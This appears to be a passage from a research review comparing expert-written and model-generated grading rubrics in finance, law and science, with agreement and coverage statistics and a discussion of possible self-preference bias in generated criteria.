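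Scientists can draw grading criteria from survey papers. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the ResearchQA test has 21,400 questions in 75 research fields, with about 7.5 criteria per question. Some criteria come from survey papers by experts and others from a model's knowledge. Surveys usually change more slowly than share prices but, like clinical guidelines, they can lag behind new results.

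### Direct comparisons of experts and models

The most detailed comparison of expert-written and model-generated rubrics is in finance. Lee and colleagues used 125 questions from three tests with published expert-written rubrics. GPT-5.6 Sol researched and wrote new rubrics, and Claude Opus 5 reopened Sol's sources and repeated its calculations. Finance experts provided general guidance and screened a bank of reusable tasks. The researchers then used both sets of rubrics to score the same answers from eight other models.

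The table also includes a simpler method, in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the rubric in one step. In the last two rows, coverage requires matching the expected value as well as the requirement.

| | BigFinanceBench | FrontierFinance | Finance Agent Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 48 | 27 |
| Kendall's tau with expert rubrics, one step | 0.488 | 0.494 | 0.579 |
| Kendall's tau with expert rubrics, full system | 0.616 | 0.510 | 0.678 |
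| Average difference in score, one step | 26.3 points | 22.2 points | 31.7 points |
| Average difference in score, full system | 19.0 points | 22.2 points | 19.2 points |
| Expert criteria covered, one step | 32.5% | 32.9% | 46.4% |
| Expert criteria covered, full system | 60.8% | 40.7% | 80.8% |

With eight answers per question and no ties, a tau of 0.616 means the two rubrics put about 23 of the 28 pairs of answers in the same order. But the scores differed by about 20 points out of 100, so a bank that required a minimum score could approve a system under one rubric and reject it under the other.

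Checking the sources accounted for much of the improvement. Without the reviews, coverage on BigFinanceBench fell from 60.8% to 41.9%, and the average score difference rose from 19.0 to 28.5 points. Agreement on the ranking fell furthest, to 0.485, when the researchers removed the step that separates the general task from the details of the question. That result exaggerates the step's importance, because 11 of the 50 attempts failed without it and counted as zero.

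The full system covered the fewest expert criteria on FrontierFinance. The experts' rubrics for that test list many facts that the questions do not request, so some of the missed criteria may have been unnecessary. In the blind comparison of whole rubrics for this test, the company's analysts rarely preferred the experts' versions. As in medicine, the comparison does not include a second expert's rubric. It also concerns investment research, so the results may not apply to accounting or consulting.

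In law, no published study seems to have compared expert-written and generated rubrics for the same tasks. Nagl concludes that generated rubrics fall short of expert ones, but none of the 19 legal studies in the survey's main table makes that comparison. The closest evidence comes from KCL-Essay, a test based on Korean bar-exam questions. A model generated its rubrics from expert solutions, and attorneys reviewed 27% of the rubrics. Scores from these rubrics correlated with attorneys' scores at about 0.8, and at 0.7 on the hard questions. Attorneys' scores correlated with one another at 0.93, but that figure comes from the easy questions.

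In another study in Nagl's survey, giving GPT-5 an expert sample solution and grading scheme raised its agreement with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 on German criminal-law papers and from 0.58 to 0.91 on public-law papers. The same material lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, so the benefit depends on the model. With little extra work, researchers could also test a scheme that a model generated from the same sample solution and compare it with the expert one.

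Lee and colleagues took their method of comparing scores from *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates generated rubrics for reproducing scientific experiments. The science and finance tasks both have results that a grader can check, so they may suit generated criteria better than a question about legal tactics.

Generated criteria may also favour the model that wrote them. Wang and colleagues criticise DeepResearch Bench, a test of research reports, because Gemini 2.5 Pro generated both its criteria and its reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored more than 48.5 out of 50 on each of the test's four measures, by far the best result. However, *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* describes the reference answers as expert-written. Even if Wang and colleagues are right, the high scores could come from the reference answers as well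 as the criteria. Rescoring the same reports with criteria from another company's model, while keeping the reference answers, would show how much the criteria contributed.
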